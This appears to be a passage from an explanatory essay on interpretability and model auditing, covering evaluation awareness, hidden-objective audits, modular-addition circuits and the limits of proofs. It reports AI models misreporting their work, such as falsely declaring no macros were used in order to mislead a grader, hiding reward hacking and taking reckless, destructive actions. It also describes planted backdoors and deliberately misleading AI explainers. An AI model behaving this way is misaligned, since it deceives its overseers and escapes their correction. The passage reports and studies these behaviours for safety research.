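The comparison of snapshots gave a more worrying result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. During training, features that represent being evaluated became much more active on tests for unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that suppress such representations, both in scenarios staged to tempt the model into misbehaving and in longer audits. Examiners found nothing particularly concerning in the same comparison for Opus 4.6.

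NLA readings suggested why Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced in April 2026, made a false statement. A training task forbade the use of macros, small reusable pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. The NLA's text described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model's output contained no such reasoning. Anyone can confirm from the script that the declaration was false, but the motive is inferred from the NLA's text.

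According to *Section 4a* of hugobowne's third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, this was a regular pattern, with features for rule-breaking and concealment active during forbidden actions even when the written reasoning gave no hint. Anthropic had set aside 24 hours to test the model before its staff could use it in agentic tools. It ran about a dozen lines of investigation in parallel, but according to the summary they missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later.

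Anthropic reports something similar for Mythos 5, which followed in June. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and internal evidence indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Developers can infer from this that the model was not simply unaware of the rule. To prevent the behaviour, they would also need to know why the model acted despite representing the action as a transgression.

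### Exercises with a known answer

Nobody knows what a real audit missed, so the audit can't reveal its own failures. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. They trained the model to get high scores from its reward model, the program that rates answers during training, by exploiting that program's errors. The training began with invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

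Four teams investigated without knowing the objective. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and trick conversations. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, but the result does show that people could find a hidden objective when they had nearly everything the developer had.

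Access to the training data made the motive much easier for those teams to find. In the later experiment with NLAs, an AI agent without that data still found the motive in up to 15% of attempts. In a typical successful attempt, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in the answer, and found that the NLA's reading linked the choice to known errors in reward models. Some readings named the Oxford study. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text yielded a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind it.

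NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through the model described individual habits but not the motive, which appeared only in readings from just before the midpoint. The NLA hardly increased the number of odd habits the agent found. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching alone worked so well that the NLA was almost a distraction.

A success rate of 15% also means that a clean result says little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds such an objective 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If one audit finds nothing, the chance becomes

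(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

Ten independent audits that all find nothing would lower it to about 2%. But ten audits that all use an NLA at the wrong layer might miss the same thing, and would then provide little more evidence than one.

### Planted and natural objectives

The hidden objective in this exercise may have been unusually easy to find, even though its makers trained the model to conceal it. Their documents described the objective in plain English, so the model had learned words for it that an NLA could use. An objective that arises by accident may have no name, and it may be a loose collection of habits that differ between situations, whereas the planted one was the single cause of dozens of behaviours. The teams also knew there was something to find and could stop when they found it.

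Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and notes that in a real case the responsible training data might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible. The language-switching case is encouraging because examiners found the source of a fault that nobody had planted. But that fault was easy to notice, since the model replied in Russian to an English message. An objective that nobody planted and that rarely affects behaviour would give examiners no such obvious sign to investigate.

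### Who gets to look

All the internal findings about Claude described above come from the company that built it. Outside testers had little time with Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute tested it over three working days. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first snapshot less than two weeks before release and a second one two days later. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour but declined to give a formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Both organisations' published summaries describe how the model behaved in test scenarios and report no measurements of its activations. The team that failed in the hidden-objective exercise had similar access.

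*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* objects that a few days is not enough and that most of the evaluation is Claude evaluating Claude. Claude models served as auditors, graders and filters, and the text tool was also made from Claude. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for favouritism and found that it raised scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when it believed that Claude had written a transcript. This answers only part of the objection, since evaluators from one family may agree because they share the same assumptions, as *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues.

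These difficulties remain in more recent releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may suspect they are being tested more often than the company believes.

In November, such suspicions appeared more often in the outputs of Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The UK institute, METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release. The blogger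 thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version better at AI research than the released one. The results of an outside test may therefore describe a slightly different model from the one people use.

### The grade on release day

When Opus 4.6 came out, its developer had reached the first grade of understanding for many of the model's features, and the second for selected moments in selected transcripts. An independent method supported some of those readings. The developer had partly reached the third grade for a few behaviours, such as the wrongly reported tool result and the answer of 48, where a graph identified the competing causes. Users had only the developer's account of these findings.

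Nobody had the fourth grade. Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 lists its work on the model's internals under "exploratory" investigations, as one of several kinds of evidence.

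## Whether a complete human understanding is possible

Nobody has explained a whole language model, so the debate over whether anyone could starts from much smaller networks. One of the most thoroughly explained has roughly 226,000 parameters. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it only to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the network's algorithm.

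### Addition on a circle

Hours on a clock add in the same way, with 12 in place of 113. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because the hand starts again after a full turn. On a clock face with 113 marks, each number has an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, or 117.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 37.

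The network does this with sines and cosines, which give the coordinates of a point on a circle. It first turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how many marks separate one number from the next. Its attention and perceptron then combine the two inputs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

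Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is right.

One circle doesn't separate the answers well. With k = 14, the answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 marks is almost a full turn. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the one that is 8 too high gets 1.4.

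Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with formulas. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula that used only one of the five values of k. Replacing these neurons with the formulas raised the network's loss by 3% and didn't change its accuracy. Removing any of the five values from the output made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. The network had only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could examine all of them.

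The network memorised its training sums early on but began to get new sums right only after about 10,000 rounds of training. Using the account, Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the network's output came from the five circles and found that the circuit had been forming since about round 1,400, which test results had not shown. They still could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

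*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that even this account describes what the perceptron produces but not how its neurons produce it.

### Clock or pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks use a different algorithm. They called the first algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza appeared in networks whose attention always draws equally on both inputs. These networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the circle the midpoint is in.

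The method fails for numbers on opposite sides. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The two algorithms therefore predict different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor approaches zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got only 32.8% of the sums right with one circle but 91.4% with three, because inputs that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

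Many networks fit neither description. Among the one-layer networks that solved the task perfectly, only about 34% arranged the numbers in circles by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study.

Researchers now dispute whether networks learn the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and analysed all the neurons for one value of k together, instead of interpreting neurons one at a time. Both networks had the flat disc expected of a Pizza, and the researchers conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of a single,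 more abstract procedure, related to an old theorem for identifying a number from its remainders.

Nearly three years after the first account, researchers still disagreed about the intermediate steps a network uses to add two numbers. The accounts agree on the circles, but understanding the whole network also requires getting the steps right.

### From an explanation to a proof

A proof would at least establish what a network can be relied on to do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations into proofs on an even simpler task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small networks without perceptrons. These networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

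The most direct proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million, and count the right answers. Nobody could do this for a language model, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens. Gross and colleagues therefore used their explanation to cover many inputs at once. For example, they showed that they could prove the model answers an input correctly by checking simpler inputs with at most three different numbers.

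| What the proof uses | Calculations per network | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation, in its best version | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the networks made the proofs far shorter but also weaker, because the explanation is only approximately true. The networks contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. Suppose 50 irregularities can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case they shift it by 5, but if they are independent, the typical shift is only about 0.7. If the right answer leads by 2, the network will almost always be correct, but the proof will fail. Gross and colleagues regard this build-up of errors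 as a key obstacle, and they encountered it in networks with only one layer.

### Knowledge that does not compress

The formula for modular addition can replace 12,769 separate answers because they all follow one rule. Much knowledge of the world follows no such rule. Nobody could work out that Austin is the capital of Texas from the capitals of the other states, so any complete account of the facts stored in a model has to list that one and millions like it.

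Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a system terabytes in size may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. This is a central part of their case against mechanistic interpretability. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 50 years would get through about 13 gigabytes. Even if 99% of the parameters were redundant, the remaining 20 gigabytes would be more than that person could read.

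They also argue that the research has produced little for the effort. They cite, for example, a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers traced how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. The explanation worked much less well when the options were labeled with random letters instead of A to D.

One reply is that science routinely explains large systems without listing their contents. A librarian can understand how a library works without reading the books, and engineers use the gas laws without tracking molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this point, and want researchers to start with patterns of activity that represent whole concepts. A truth direction is roughly such a pattern. Their argument therefore counts against explaining a model part by part more than against understanding it at all.

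A chosen level of description has to leave details out, though, and that is safe only if the details don't matter. The gas laws work because the differences between molecules average out. Averaging doesn't make it safe to ignore a hidden behaviour that appears on one prompt in a billion, because the harm may come from that one prompt. A high-level account could predict a model's ordinary behaviour very well and still miss the rare one.

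Yoshua Bengio's doubt that people would ever interpret the inside of neural networks is also about a complete account. He has since been a senior adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues, who warn that the gap between what models do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. The two positions are compatible because a partial account can make a system safer even if nobody ever completes it.

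### Circuits that are hard to find

Even if a short explanation exists, people have to find it. A network with 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰, and any of them might be the smallest circuit that can perform a task by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many searches of this kind are intractable for multilayer perceptrons. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no method can solve every case of these searches in a reasonable time. Many stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough, though some more modest searches are feasible.

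These proofs concern the worst case, the hardest network anyone could construct. Companies routinely solve scheduling and chip-checking problems that are just as hard in the worst case, because real ones have structure that a program can exploit. Trained networks have structure too. Nanda and colleagues noticed repeating patterns, guessed that circles were involved, and tested the guess, instead of searching all the subsets of 512 neurons. Researchers also seldom need the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees despite the hardness results.

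The reply is weaker if someone has deliberately made the network hard to read. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography to show that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network that no efficient examiner can detect, even with access to all the parameters. People who train networks don't ordinarily try to hide anything, but nobody has proved that ordinary training always produces networks that are easy to read.

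### Dangerous combinations of harmless parts

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, doubts that interpretability will provide guarantees. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that it is much harder to show that a model contains no deception than to find some, because researchers can't tell how much their tools have missed. He still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Even a full set of labels might miss a dangerous combination, such as bleach and ammonia, two ordinary cleaning products that release a poisonous gas when mixed.

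However, understanding one part limits what the others can be doing, sometimes strongly. In the addition network, 44 neurons work with k = 14 and affect the output almost entirely through the sine and cosine for that value. Someone who knows which circle a neuron belongs to therefore knows a good deal about its effect. The researchers could also delete everything outside the five circles and, because the network improved, conclude that the deleted part contained no important mechanism.

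That conclusion depended on being able to try every input. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so an unexplained part that has no effect on a million test prompts may matter on the next one. The limits that parts place on one another still help, because each well-understood part leaves fewer places for a hidden mechanism. These limits make a dangerous combination less likely, but they can't rule it out unless someone can also bound what the unexplained parts can do.

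### What observers can see

Researchers can also be thorough and still use the wrong categories. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods of brain research to a simulated chip from an early Atari games console. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, and engineers know completely how it works. When the researchers removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped only one of three games from running. Those transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which all programs can use, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The methods produced results that looked like discoveries but didn't show how the chip processes information.

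The same study gives some grounds for hope, because a complete human account of the chip exists. It describes the chip in terms of registers, adders and instructions, which nobody would reach by listing transistors. But engineers had those terms because people used them to design the chip, and a trained network comes with no such vocabulary.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) that this makes it easy to impose human categories on a model and then mistake them for discoveries about it. They point to Anthropic's attribution graphs, in which researchers group features by hand under labels such as "say a capital". They also see a conflict between performance and explanation, because networks succeed by using vast numbers of distinctions that nobody had to define in advance, and an explanation has to compress these into a few that people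 can use.

An intervention, such as swapping Texas for California, can test whether the model uses a category or only the observer does. This can rule out a bad category, but it doesn't supply a better one.

Researchers sometimes find a better way to analyse a network. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number had long looked much messier than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the mess came from analysing them with the mathematics of addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 is 3⁷. Powers of 3 repeat after six steps, so this equals 3¹, or 3, which is the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. Analysing the networks in terms of these exponents made their algorithm readable.

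Mathematicians had known about these exponents for centuries, so the researchers had a good idea to try. If a model has learned a regularity in biology or finance that no human has described, researchers may have no existing idea to try. People might still invent one, as they did for heat, but they might not do so while the model is in use.

### When another AI does the explaining

AI systems can read far more of a network than people can, and are increasingly used to do so. Whether people then understand the network depends on what they can do with the result. Pafla and colleagues give the example of a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. A simple rule gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a blood test showing a raised marker, half a point for being over 65, and −1 for a clear cause outside the heart. A patient who reaches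 2 points sees the specialist that day. A nurse whose patient has 1.5 points knows exactly what a positive blood test would change. The clinic later adds a chatbot, which gives fluent reasons but, when asked what would happen if only the blood test changed, replies that it depends on the overall picture.

By that standard, someone who reads an AI's explanation of a model understands the model only as far as the explanation lets them predict what a change would do. Their argument concerns everyday users of chatbots, and they accept that experts can use internal methods for debugging. But the standard is reasonable for experts too.

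The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has proposed dropping the requirement that people understand the explanation. It wants formal explanations that computers can find and use, even if they are far too long to read. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, is a precedent. It relied on a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. People know that the theorem is true, but reading the cases would tell them little about why.

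The build-up of noise hampers strict proofs, so the Center works on a weaker kind of argument, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Such an argument treats two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a harmful output requires two internal parts to be active, and each is active on one input in 1,000. The first estimate of the chance that both are active is one in a million. If someone then shows that the second part is active half the time when the first is, the estimate rises to one in 2,000.

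The method addresses Nanda's worry about combinations because it looks for parts that act together and estimates how often they do. Its estimates are less reliable than proofs, since an overlooked connection can make one 500 times too low. Nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a whole language model.

A formal explanation would let people rule out a behaviour without having an account of the model in their heads, two things that the fourth grade of understanding combines. People would still have to check the program that verifies the explanation, which should be short enough to read, and confirm that the model it examined is the one in use. The hardest part to check would be the statement that the program verifies. "Gives the largest of four numbers" has an exact meaning, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "never deceives its users", and a flawless argument about the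 wrong definition would not protect users.

Explanations in words need a different check. If an AI writes a million descriptions of neurons, and people test 300 chosen at random without finding a mistake, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. That still allows almost 10,000 errors. This check is also suited only to accidental errors. If the explainer misdescribes a single neuron on purpose, a sample of 300 will include it only 0.03% of the time. To catch deliberate errors, people could plant mechanisms and test whether the explainer describes them correctly, as in the hidden-objective exercise, provided that it can't tell which ones they planted.
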